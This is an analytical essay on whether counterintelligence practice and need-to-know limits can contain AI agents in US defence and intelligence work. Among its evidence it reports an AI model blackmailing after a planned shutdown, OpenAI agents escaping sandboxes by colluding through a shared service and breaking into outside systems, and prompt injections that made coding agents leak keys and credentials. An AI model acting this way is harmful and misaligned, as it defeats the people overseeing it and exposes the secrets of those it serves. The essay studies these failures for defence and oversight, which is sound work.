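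The calculation changes when a single failure is enough to do the damage. Ames and Hanssen independently betrayed the same two KGB officers who were secretly helping the FBI. Ames gave them away in June 1985, and Hanssen confirmed it that October. Either betrayal was enough to expose the officers, so it did not help them that the two spies acted separately. With the same invented numbers, if 100 officers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of betrayal, the chance of at least one traitor is about 63 per cent. For 100 copies of one model, the chance of any failure is still 1 per cent, but all 100 fail together. Security agencies are used to the officers' kind of risk, where there is often a traitor somewhere and the aim is to limit what that person can reach. They have little experience with a workforce that is almost always sound but occasionally corrupt in every office at once.

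A human checker would restore some independence, provided that the person reads the underlying reports and does not just approve the model's summary.

### Punishment and repair

Fear of punishment seems to have influenced Hanssen. He told his debriefers that if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, "I would never have done it", and he said financial disclosure would have deterred him most. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General doubted some of his other accounts, but his behaviour fits this one. He broke off contact with the KGB in December 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew the FBI and CIA had begun a new search for spies.

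The threat of prison or a lost pension can deter people, but not AI models. Threatening to switch a model off is a poor substitute, since a planned shutdown preceded the blackmail in Anthropic's experiment. Unlike employers, developers can retrain a model to change its behaviour, and the change carries over to every later copy. Pistillo and colleagues point to the practice of engaging human insiders who seem to be heading toward a harmful act, and retraining is the nearest equivalent for a model. But retraining may not hold in situations the trainers did not anticipate, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

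Deterrence still works on the people around a model. A developer who sabotages it can go to prison, and a company that conceals a fault can lose its contracts. This covers the dangers that Michael described in the Anthropic dispute, a rogue employee and an unreliable supplier. Deterrence does nothing about a fault that nobody intended or knows about, because no one is choosing to cause or hide it.

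Damage assessment is the measure that could improve most with AI models. With people, it depends on old access records and on what the offender is willing and able to remember. After his arrest, Ames said he had given the Soviets information on more than a hundred cases and could not remember the details of others. The FBI's records were little help in Hanssen's case. When the bureau learned in 1986 that the two KGB officers were under arrest, it formed a task force to find out who had betrayed them. Document controls were so poor that the task force could not establish which FBI staff had had access to the two cases, so it investigated none of them. In September 1987 it reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

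Good logs would show within minutes what a model had access to. If the agency had also kept a copy of the exact version it used, investigators could give that copy the same reports the model received on the day in question, see which ones it left out, and repeat the test enough times to separate a pattern from chance. They could then remove or reword one report and see whether the conclusion changed. Investigators can't run these tests on a human analyst because they can't return him to his earlier state of mind.

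Tracing how the briefing affected officials' decisions, which Graves emphasises, would be as hard as before, because the model holds no record of those effects. The rest of the investigation would depend on the agency having planned ahead. If it had let a supplier replace and delete the old version, or had logged the model's answers but not the reports it was given, the investigators would be no better off than the FBI's task force in 1987.

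## Whether need-to-know limits survive the use of AI agents

Most checks try to establish whether a person or a model deserves trust. Need-to-know limits the damage even when the agency gets that judgment wrong, because a traitor cannot give away a file they were never allowed to open. It should carry over to AI agents more easily than background checks or the polygraph, since it doesn't depend on the subject having a past or fearing prison. But agencies want AI agents largely because they can read far more than a person and connect what they find, and need-to-know restricts that reading.

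### Two rules for computers

In the 1960s, people who worked at two levels of secrecy often needed two computers. Paul Karger, then with the US Air Force, had to leave a Confidential machine, cross a yard, show a guard his pass and log on to a Secret machine more than a dozen times a day. The Pentagon wanted single machines that could hold both kinds of material without leaks. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), a report from the research organisation MITRE, described such a machine mathematically and precisely defined "security" and "compromise". In essence, the Bell-LaPadula scheme forbids a program to read data above its own level or write data to a lower one.

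The first rule limits what programs can read, as clearances already did for people. The second rule was new and was aimed at hostile software. An enemy could hide instructions in a useful program and wait for someone with a clearance to run it. The program would then read secrets on that person's authority and copy them to a place where the enemy could collect them. Under the second rule, the program can still read the secrets but cannot copy them to a lower classification level. The designers assumed that software would contain bugs and traps, that most staff were careless and that some were dishonest.

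The same scheme covers compartments. Each file has a label made up of a level and a set of compartments, and a program may open the file only if it is cleared for that level and all of those compartments. In many versions, whatever the program writes afterwards takes on the labels of everything it has read. If it opens a file marked Secret Crypto and then one marked Secret Nuclear, its next file will be marked Secret Crypto Nuclear, even if nothing in that file is secret.

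*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives a rule for who may read information an AI agent derives from documents. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, then only Bob and Carol may read anything derived from both.

Agencies trust an analyst who holds several compartments to write a paper from one and keep the others out of it. Without that trust, nobody could edit a Top Secret report down to a Secret version. A language model, by contrast, draws on its whole input at once. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by computer security researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, concludes that for now people must assume a model's output carries the labels of everything that went in. The result is "label explosion", in which every document ends up with every label and the labels become meaningless.

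Memory adds to the problem. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist from one query to the next, computes an agent's label by combining the labels of all the information its planning component has seen. An agent that remembers a month of work therefore carries every label from that month, unless it can forget.

Someone also has to decide what an agent needs to know. An official can decide this for an analyst once per assignment, but an agent's task changes with every request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with phone apps. A developer can list an app's permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of jobs, whereas an agent's permissions have to depend on what the user types. Nobody can yet translate such requests into exact permissions and guarantee that the result is correct. A second language model could decide the permissions, but its decisions would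 be unpredictable and an attacker could fool it.

### Sixty analysts and four compartments

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office has sixty analysts and four compartments, and each analyst has access to two. There are six possible pairs of compartments, and the office spreads its staff evenly, so ten analysts have access to each pair.

Each compartment is in three of the six pairs, so thirty people may read a report that draws on it alone. Only one pair covers any two compartments, so ten people may read a report that draws on both. Nobody may read a report that draws on three, not even the analyst who asked for it. The last column of the table shows what happens if the office clears every analyst for three compartments.

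| Compartments a report draws on | Readers if each analyst holds two | Readers if each analyst holds three |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 45 |
| Two | 10 | 30 |
| Three | 0 | 15 |
| Four | 0 | 0 |

An agent that searches both of its analyst's compartments by default will reduce the number of people who can read its answers. If a question needed only one compartment, for example, the answer could have gone to thirty people, but because the agent opened both, it can go to only ten. Designers can avoid this by having the agent open the second compartment only when the first does not hold the answer.

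Design cannot fix the problem in the third row. A link between three compartments may be the most valuable thing an agent could find, because no analyst in the office could notice it. To use the link, a manager has to relax the need-to-know limits. Clearing everyone for three compartments gives such a report fifteen readers, but a single traitor could then betray three-quarters of the office's secrets instead of half. Alternatively, an official cleared for all three could review each report and release a trimmed version. This works if there are few reports, but agents produce many.

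### The pressure to let agents read more

Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst who works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, describes "kind of a Catch-22" in the Fortune article *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026). An assistant that has taken in enough to be useful knows too much, and one that hasn't can't do its job. Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, says "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every assistant knows all of an agency's secrets. An Iraq analyst, for example, could ask for the real names of sources in Asia.

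Contractors address this by keeping the secrets out of the model. Each analyst's assistant gets a library of documents that the analyst may see. When the analyst asks a question, the software searches that library and sends the relevant passages to a commercial model on secure servers, and the model writes an answer. Such systems often erase the exchange at the end of the session. The Iraq analyst's library contains nothing on Chinese weapons, and the model never trained on such files, so no wording of a question can extract them. Raymond's company prepares documents for these libraries and profits from the problem he describes, but the design does follow both of Bell and LaPadula's rules. It does not resolve Harding's dilemma, because the assistant can find only the links that its analyst could have found with enough time.

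The Pentagon has not said whether it will build its systems this way. An official told German that the department wants AI tools at "all classification levels", but declined to answer questions about the software architecture.

Staff are also pressing for agents with more reach. In September an official complained to Vincent that "I can't build agents" on government systems or have GenAI.mil inside an email inbox. The Pentagon counts hundreds of thousands of agents built on that platform, so the official may have meant agents that can work across other systems. If such agents are still rare, need-to-know limits at the Pentagon have not yet been tested under the hardest conditions.

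Training models on classified data would strain the need-to-know rule more than any search tool. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could do this. Until then, according to The Decoder, models had been allowed to read classified data but not to learn from it. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the companies would train copies of their models in a data centre approved for classified work, and the Pentagon would still own the data.

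An agency can restrict each part of a library separately, but a trained model is a single set of weights. If the office in the example trained a model on all four compartments, the model would carry all four labels, and under a strict reading none of the sixty analysts could use it. Given Beieler's warning about forgetting, the office also couldn't be sure of removing a compartment afterwards. It could instead train a separate model for each of the six pairs, but twenty compartments would produce 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations of any size.

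Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS and formerly led policy work at OpenAI and Google, told MIT Technology Review that it is fairly easy to keep a model trained on classified data from leaking secrets to the public internet. He worried more about leaks inside the Pentagon, according to The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026). If departments with different clearances shared one model, it might reveal an operative's name to an office that had no need to know it. The Pentagon planned to train models first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how accurate and effective they became. Because those trials involve no secrets, they can't show much about whether a model would leak them.

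President Trump added to the pressure in June with a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the intelligence director, the NSA and two departments 120 days to start "joint AI data and model exchanges, accessible across multiple enclaves", according to the White House text. An enclave is a part of a network with its own security rules. Small Wars Journal (2026) interprets the order as an attempt to close the gap that classification and procurement rules have opened between troops and commercial AI users.

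The order applies only as far as existing authorities allow, so it does not repeal need-to-know, and agencies could obey both. Information may always move to a higher classification level, so a model trained on public data can go into any enclave. But a model trained on one enclave's secrets carries that enclave's label and may not go to users who lack the clearance. An agency could therefore exchange models or train them on one enclave's secrets without breaking need-to-know, but if it did both with the same model, it would have to give up either the exchange or the rule for that model.

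### Software that helps decide what is secret

Bell and LaPadula's rules enforce labels even when the labels are wrong. If someone marks a source's name Unclassified, the system will let the name go anywhere. Accurate labels therefore matter as much as the rules that enforce them, and in October the Pentagon began using AI to help produce labels.

Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the pilot programme in a memo dated 5 October. Lawrence reports that it will use the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI-aided tools developed by the Air Force, and that a first small deployment is due within six months. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, the ones that first make information secret. Until now, only specially designated officials have made those decisions.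 The system might only record and check their choices, but in an August notice the Air Force asked industry to replace a "manual, human-intensive" process, which suggests a larger role.

The Air Force has good reasons to want help. Its notice blamed outdated programs for high error rates and frequent over-classification among the hundreds of officials who classify information, and mentioned a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, expects automation to reduce some of these mistakes, and thinks most of the information is not sensitive enough for an error to matter much. He also sees a risk that automation could misclassify information on a larger scale, and that adversaries could piece together a secret from harmless-looking fragments released one by one. At a hypothetical error rate of one page in a thousand, about 140,000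 pages of the backlog would be labeled wrongly. The officials may well do worse today, but they make different mistakes from one another, while a single system could make the same mistake on every document of a certain kind.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* divides any secure system into a small trusted part, which has to work correctly, and everything else, which may fail or turn hostile without breaking the system's guarantees. The paper puts the labels in the trusted part and the AI model outside it, even if the model seems well behaved. Letting a model assign the labels moves it into the trusted part. The Pentagon did not immediately say which models the pilot would use, or whether it had any concerns about using them this way.

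### Fewer people who can check

Secrecy limits what an agent can give away, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find out that the agent has gone wrong. Much of the public knowledge about misbehaving agents comes from commercial products. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on tools such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code, and in all eleven, information went somewhere it should not have. In one, someone hid an instruction in a code file, and Claude Code read secret keys and sent them out inside a routine network command. Its developers required human approval for many commands that could leak data, but not for this one. Because the attack is public, anyone running a similar agent can check for the same flaw.

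If an agent did this on a Top Secret network, the report of it would probably be Top Secret as well. A hospital would not hear of it, and neither would another agency whose staff lacked access to the right compartment. Security staff have good reason for this secrecy, because an enemy could exploit a published flaw. But it may leave each agency to discover the same fault for itself.

Suppliers also see less. Anthropic cannot watch how Pentagon staff use a deployed model, so a full investigation would need both the agency's transcripts and the company's access to the model's internals. Company staff can get clearances, but The Daily Perspective reports that this would happen only in rare cases under the training plan.

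Reporters have had to sue even for contract documents. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept went to court to get. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", which also came out through a lawsuit. An account of an AI failure inside a secret operation would be much harder to obtain.

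Compartments also reduce checking inside an agency. In the office of sixty, if an agent drafts a report from two compartments, nine people besides the analyst who requested it are allowed to compare the draft with its sources. If the office makes an exception so that one senior official can read a report drawn from three compartments, nobody else can check it. Only readers who can see what the agent saw can catch the omissions that worried Graves, and the reports that benefit most from an agent's wide reading would have the fewest such readers.

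### Limiting the damage from an agent nobody understands

Defenders of need-to-know can reply that an agency should rely on access limits because it can't rely on checking. The approach in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* aims to block forbidden actions whatever the cause, including an attacker's trick, a model error or wrong goals. This partly answers the complaint that security officers look only for foreign spies. An officer who confines an agent to one compartment for fear of Chinese sabotage also limits what it could reveal if it were misaligned, even if the officer never considered misalignment.

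In the example, an agent working for one analyst can expose at most two of the four compartments. But the sixty agents are probably copies of one model and would share any flaw. Two of them could together expose all four compartments if one works for an analyst with access to the first two and the other for an analyst with access to the last two. Need-to-know limits therefore don't contain a shared flaw unless the agency also controls what the agents can send out and whether they can reach one another.

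Barriers between AI agents have already failed in a commercial laboratory. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off, agents in separate sandboxes used a shared software-download service to communicate with each other and get around limits on internet access. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* blames the way the company built the barriers and does not conclude that barriers are useless. Agents in different compartments of a classified network are also likely to share services, if only for software updates, so an agency would have to check each one as a possible route between compartments.

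Need-to-know limits also don't protect an agent from harmful content in the material it is allowed to read. Intelligence agencies spend much of their time on material written by adversaries, and an intercepted document could contain instructions meant for the agent that processes it. In 1975 the computer scientist Ken Biba reversed Bell and LaPadula's rules to stop untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require trustworthy data. *SPA* tracks labels for both secrecy and trustworthiness. Strict trustworthiness rules would bar an agent from doing anything important once it had read an intercepted email, so agencies would face pressure to make exceptions to those rules too.

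Cleared government evaluators could make up for some of the lost outside scrutiny. The White House memorandum requires standard methods for testing AI "at appropriate classification levels", and calls for a test range for national security uses if Congress funds it. The NSA's AI Security Center may also run joint exercises with willing companies, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, though the clause allowing this is meant to protect the companies' technology from theft. These evaluators can see transcripts that academics will not. A spill of data between compartments also meets the memorandum's definition of an AI incident. The memorandum provides for publishing the testing methods "where appropriate", but has no such provision for the results.

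## Whether security staff are in fact warier than civilians

Rules such as need-to-know restrain an AI agent regardless of what the people around it think, but the third premise of the hopeful argument is that security staff come to distrust AI sooner than civilians do. Testing this properly would mean asking both groups the same questions at the same time and matching them for age, education and familiarity with AI. Nobody appears to have published such a study of counterintelligence officers or intelligence analysts. The nearest substitutes are a survey of national security practitioners with no civilian group, many polls of the general public, and an experiment that compares future army officers with civilians who did the same task three years earlier.

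### The practitioners' survey

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, questioned 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87 per cent of them serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They include retired generals, intelligence leaders and former assistant secretaries.

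Respondents' median estimate was a 33 per cent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, so respondents disagreed widely. Some may have pictured a rogue superintelligence, and others an agent that exceeds its instructions. Twenty-six per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

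The researchers also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35 per cent, set the limit below 1 per cent, while 24 per cent were too uncertain to name a figure. Of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, 61 per cent put the risk at or above the level they would accept. That is about 34 people, less than a third of the full sample. Nine of them placed the risk in the same range as their limit, so they may find it just tolerable.

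The respondents were worried, but the institute's way of recruiting them would probably have found worried people in any profession. It sent 350 invitations through its own professional networks and contacts that respondents suggested, and offered $150 for a completed survey. About 93 per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who regard AI as an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which hosts a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, funded the survey. This may have affected which questions the researchers asked and who agreed to answer, though it doesn't make the answers false.

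Few of the respondents belong to the group the hopeful argument is about. Of those with government experience, 21 per cent, or about twenty people, had served in an intelligence agency. The researchers did not count counterintelligence staff separately. More than half of the respondents gave technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, and 16 per cent gave intelligence.

The respondents' fears partly fit the objection that security agencies look for an enemy. When they ranked the threats that AI poses to the United States, 72 per cent put misuse by adversaries in their top three, and only 39 per cent chose the gradual surrender of human agency to AI systems. But among the 42 people who answered separate questions on nuclear weapons, 62 per cent put mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations among the top three risks, and the same share chose people's tendency to rely on the machine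 when time is short. Sabotage worried them less. Respondents apparently did worry about the machine itself when they had a particular use in mind.

### Civilians are worried too

Americans are more anxious about AI than they were in 2021, though the rise has been uneven. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in June 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Almost all of that increase came between 2022 and 2023, and the figure has barely moved since. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2 per cent too slowly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good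 fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026.

Practitioners and the public answered roughly comparable questions on one subject, the speed of AI development versus safety, and the public sounded more cautious. Among the practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 38 per cent favoured a balance between the two, 32 per cent favoured safety and 29 per cent favoured speed. In a Gallup survey of US adults, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 9 per cent wanted the fastest possible development (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). A Fox News poll of registered voters found a similar split, with eight in ten favouring careful development and two in ten rapid development (Balara, 2025).

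The questions were worded differently, and the polls of the public offered no obvious middle choice. But even if every practitioner who chose balance had picked safety instead, 70 per cent would have favoured safety, compared with 80 per cent of the public, and the share favouring speed would still have been three times the public's 9 per cent.

One possible reason is that people who work on national security give more weight to the race with China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, based on a February 2026 poll of 1,741 registered voters, describes voters as consistently preferring rules even if America loses its lead. A professional habit of watching foreign rivals could make a person both suspicious of a model and reluctant to let a rival have a better one. But civilians also think about foreign threats. Vigers and Lall found in *American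 Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87 per cent of Americans considered AI attacks by foreign governments at least somewhat likely.

AI experts are in some respects more optimistic than the public. In a 2024 Pew survey, 56 per cent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 17 per cent of the public, according to The Next Web (2026). But they share some of the practitioners' worries. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an MIT survey in which 272 AI experts named national security as one of the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risk over the next five years. The practitioners also expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by about 2032, close to the dates that professional forecasters give. The practitioners' views may therefore come largely from the wider debate about AI, which most of them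 follow for a living, and only slightly from any experience of spies and leaks.

Polls of this kind are a poor measure of whether people trust a model's answers. Much of the public's concern is about work, and 79 per cent of Americans told Gallup that AI will reduce the number of jobs in the country. Someone who fears losing a job to AI because it seems competent may also trust its answers.

### Saying and using

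People are using AI despite their worries about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots in early 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024, although the question had changed slightly. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,152 adults, also reports a significant rise in use while trust stayed low.

The practitioners were worried about AI but used it even more than the public did. Most used AI tools at least several times a week, compared with at most 49 per cent of the public, since 51 per cent do not use chatbots at all. Education and office work probably explain most of the gap, but if wariness kept people away from AI, the third premise would imply the opposite.

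Defence staff as a whole show no sign of reluctance to use AI either. About 38 per cent of employed Americans told Pew that they used chatbots for tasks at work, while more than half of the Pentagon's workforce has tried GenAI.mil. The figures are not strictly comparable, since leaders have urged Pentagon staff to try the platform and a single visit counts as trying it. Scientific American estimated that the Pentagon could replace Claude on its classified networks in minutes but would need much longer to retrain the people who had learned to rely on it.

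People can use a tool every day and still check its work, so these figures are better evidence that counterintelligence culture doesn't limit use than that it doesn't limit trust. Measuring trust requires observing what people do with the machine's advice.

### Cadets, civilians and a machine's advice

Psychologists distinguish two errors people make with advice from a machine. Automation bias is relying on the machine too much, for example by dropping a correct answer because the software gives a different one. Algorithm aversion is rejecting the machine's advice when it is right. An organisation that is good at checked trust should make few errors of either kind.

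In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested both errors on cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers. In May 2025 they showed 236 cadets pictures of aircraft and asked whether each one was friendly or enemy. The cadets could tell from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds they judged ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some of the features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which might be right or wrong, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said it had either been tested extensively or was still being tested.

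The comparison group came from an identical experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries and reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). It consisted of the 702 participants aged 25 or under who had attended university.

The cadets changed their answers about two-fifths less often than the civilians. Kahn and colleagues give the rates as 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians in one part of the paper and as 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in another, but the relative difference is similar in both.

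The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as unfinished. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made no significant difference to them. The young civilians responded neither to the description of testing nor to the type of adviser. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning closer to what the adviser deserved.

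This is the best evidence available for the third premise. It also gives some support to the second, since the cadets applied the same standard to human and machine advisers. But they showed no special suspicion of machines, and they had to take the researchers' word that the testing had happened. Pentagon staff would also have to take their department's word, under a policy of fielding new models within 30 days of release.

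The cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians and saw more good uses for it, but they were also more worried about its dangers and more sceptical of its accuracy. Among the civilians, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among the cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points.

Several differences between the groups other than a military habit of mind could explain the results. In the practice rounds the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent. The civilians did barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets also knew more about AI, were more likely to study science or engineering, and took part three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task requires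 no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. They accept that they cannot prove the cadets' training caused the difference in results.

Even if training explains the cadets' results, that training was in AI and in making decisions under pressure. Cadets are not security officers, and few have probably spent much time looking for traitors. A civilian university could teach the same lessons about AI, and its students might do as well as the cadets.

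Knowledge may matter most among people who have little of it. Kahn and colleagues report that automation bias in the original experiment followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the pattern holds for chatbots, an agency that gives everyone a powerful model and a short introduction could increase misplaced trust for a while, because many people would go from knowing nothing to knowing a little.

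Military experience does not reliably protect people from trusting automated systems too much. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses air defence incidents in the US Army and Navy, alongside accidents with Tesla's Autopilot and with Boeing and Airbus aircraft, to show how automation bias can lead knowledgeable people into obvious mistakes. Military crews can also be wrong to distrust a system. In 1988 the American warship *USS Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

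### What senior officers trust

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges, who may soon have considerable power over what the military buys, unlike cadets, who have little. Most were aged between 36 and 55. In October 2023 he asked them to imagine the Army adopting a new AI technology in a large war against an enemy of similar strength. Each officer read nine versions of the scenario, in which Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept, the number of civilian deaths and who regulated it. After each version the officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he converted to run from 0 to 1.

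Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, found that officers trusted AI more when it was precise, when it stopped short of full autonomy and when international rules governed it. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. Both averages are above the midpoint of the scale, although Lushenko had thought these officers might be primed to distrust AI, partly because military organisations tend to be conservative about new technology. The experiment had no civilian group, so it cannot show whether officers are warier than civilians.

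The officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for carrying out strikes. That ranking is sensible if the worry is immediate loss of life, but less reassuring if it is the one Graves described, a model that skews what analysts read.

Lushenko's earlier commentary describes more skepticism. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) wrote that service members generally question the merits of teaming with machines in a war against a near-peer enemy. Officers may doubt the general idea more than they doubt a particular tool whose precision and limits have been explained to them. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) also warned that officers can approve AI-enhanced weapons without trusting them. What officers say about trust may therefore not reliably predict what they will do.

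### A personal AI agent on a Pentagon network

A report about a defence contractor suggests that people who work under security rules can be as casual with AI as anyone. WIRED reported on 29 October 2026, citing unnamed sources, that someone working for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent then ran on a Defense Department network for two months (Constantin, 2026, *A Claude agent ran inside a Pentagon network for two months*).

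According to WIRED's sources, a contractor who wanted help writing code and setting up cloud servers gave an AI agent their own login details. This gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent also needed the internet for its work, and while online it appears to have sent credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website that NIST had flagged as high risk. A flaw in the site could let hackers steer an AI coding agent into stealing credentials. Several intelligence agencies use the affected system, which holds unclassified information too sensitive to release without review.

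Accenture denies wrongdoing. A spokesperson said the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", but the company did not say who had investigated them. The Defense Department declined to comment on its networks. The allegations come from anonymous sources, and no public finding has settled the matter.

If the sources are right, the contractor was an unwitting insider of the kind the 2012 insider-threat policy covers, and the agent was a second, unvetted insider. An agent that works under a person's login may be hard to tell apart from that person in the records, which would weaken the monitoring meant to catch odd behaviour. Contractors must report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, but the sources said Accenture at first did not report this one to the government.

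According to the sources, the contractor wanted to get work done faster. Samsung's engineers seem to have had much the same motive when they pasted internal source code into a chatbot in 2023. One contractor cannot represent the whole workforce, and this happened on an unclassified network, where the 2012 standards on monitoring users do not apply in full. Someone who knew about the incident was alarmed enough to tell a reporter it was "100 percent a national security threat". The case may therefore show wariness in one person and its absence in another, but on this account the alarm did not stop the agent for two months.

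Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets, would be a graver example of misplaced trust if early reports about it were right. They suggested that the people checking its recommendations had only seconds for each decision. In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues judge that those reports were probably wrong, and that the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept before a strike. If so, the commanders decided how far to trust the system when they set the rules, and an operator who doubted it would have had little say.

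## Whether distrust changes what gets deployed

An operator's doubts about an AI system matter little unless somebody with more authority acts on them. The fourth premise of the hopeful argument is that somebody will, but the organisers of the practitioners' survey are pessimistic. In the foreword to the report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Philip Reiner, who runs the institute, wrote that the national security community had largely reached the right verdict on AI but that its institutions had made too little progress in response. They called this "gap between judgment and action" the finding that underlies all the others.

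The gap is their interpretation, since the survey collected opinions and did not follow any decision from a warning to its outcome. The written answers give it some support, as many of the respondents who wrote about losing control of AI said that no framework, threshold or process exists for turning a warning sign into a decision. If so, an official who saw an agent do something alarming might have nowhere to report it. Respondents were also split on whether reliable signs would precede an AI with human-level abilities in every field, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical.

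Some respondents complained of the opposite problem. Roughly a quarter of the answers about what holds back military AI blamed slow procurement, and one respondent objected to "a culture that confuses caution with control". If they are right, caution already delays much military AI. But slow procurement delays every model, whether or not it is trustworthy, and the fourth premise requires that doubts about a particular system change what happens to that system.

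### Who can stop a system

On military networks, the power to refuse a system belongs mainly to the authorising official, who signs the authorisation to operate. In July 2025 the Army's chief information officer let corps commanders, who each lead several divisions, appoint these officials for networks used in the field (U.S. Army, *Authorizing Officials for Operational and Tactical Enclaves*, 2025). The stated reason was to support the mission, and a unit in combat can hardly wait for an office in Washington. The drawback is that the official who may refuse a system now owes the appointment to a commander who probably wants that system running.

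A month later the same office treated financial systems more strictly. The U.S. Army's *Denial of Authorization to Operate for Internal Controls Over Financial Reporting Systems* (2025) provides for withholding authorisation from systems that fail a cybersecurity audit. Under a rule like this, a failed audit is grounds for refusal, so someone who distrusts a system that fails does not have to persuade others to reject it.

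A similar rule for AI would need an inspection that a model could fail. Several survey respondents wrote that the government has no independent way to evaluate models and has to trust companies' claims. Officials could write a rule in advance against some behaviour, such as opening files outside an assigned compartment, but they would find it much harder to write one against leaving the wrong reports out of a briefing.

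Other people can also hinder a deployment they have doubts about. Military lawyers can object that a use is unlawful, and inspectors general can investigate it. Some respondents thought that removing this kind of oversight could be "deeply catastrophic". Congress can withhold money. But the adoption orders work against all of them, and a refusal is fairly safe from reversal only if it rests on a law.

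### An Army network at "very high risk"

A dispute over an Army network in 2025 shows what can happen when the person who doubts a system also has authority over it. Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, combines data from many military systems into one picture for commanders and runs AI programs on it. The defence technology company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. Anduril said a version was working in a field test eight weeks later.

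On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's authorising official for the prototype, signed a memo telling colleagues to treat the system as "very high risk". According to the Reuters report *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), any authorised user could reach every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, and no log recorded what users did. The network also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One contained 25 serious flaws, and three others each had more than 200 possible flaws awaiting assessment. Chiulli thought an adversary could well gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

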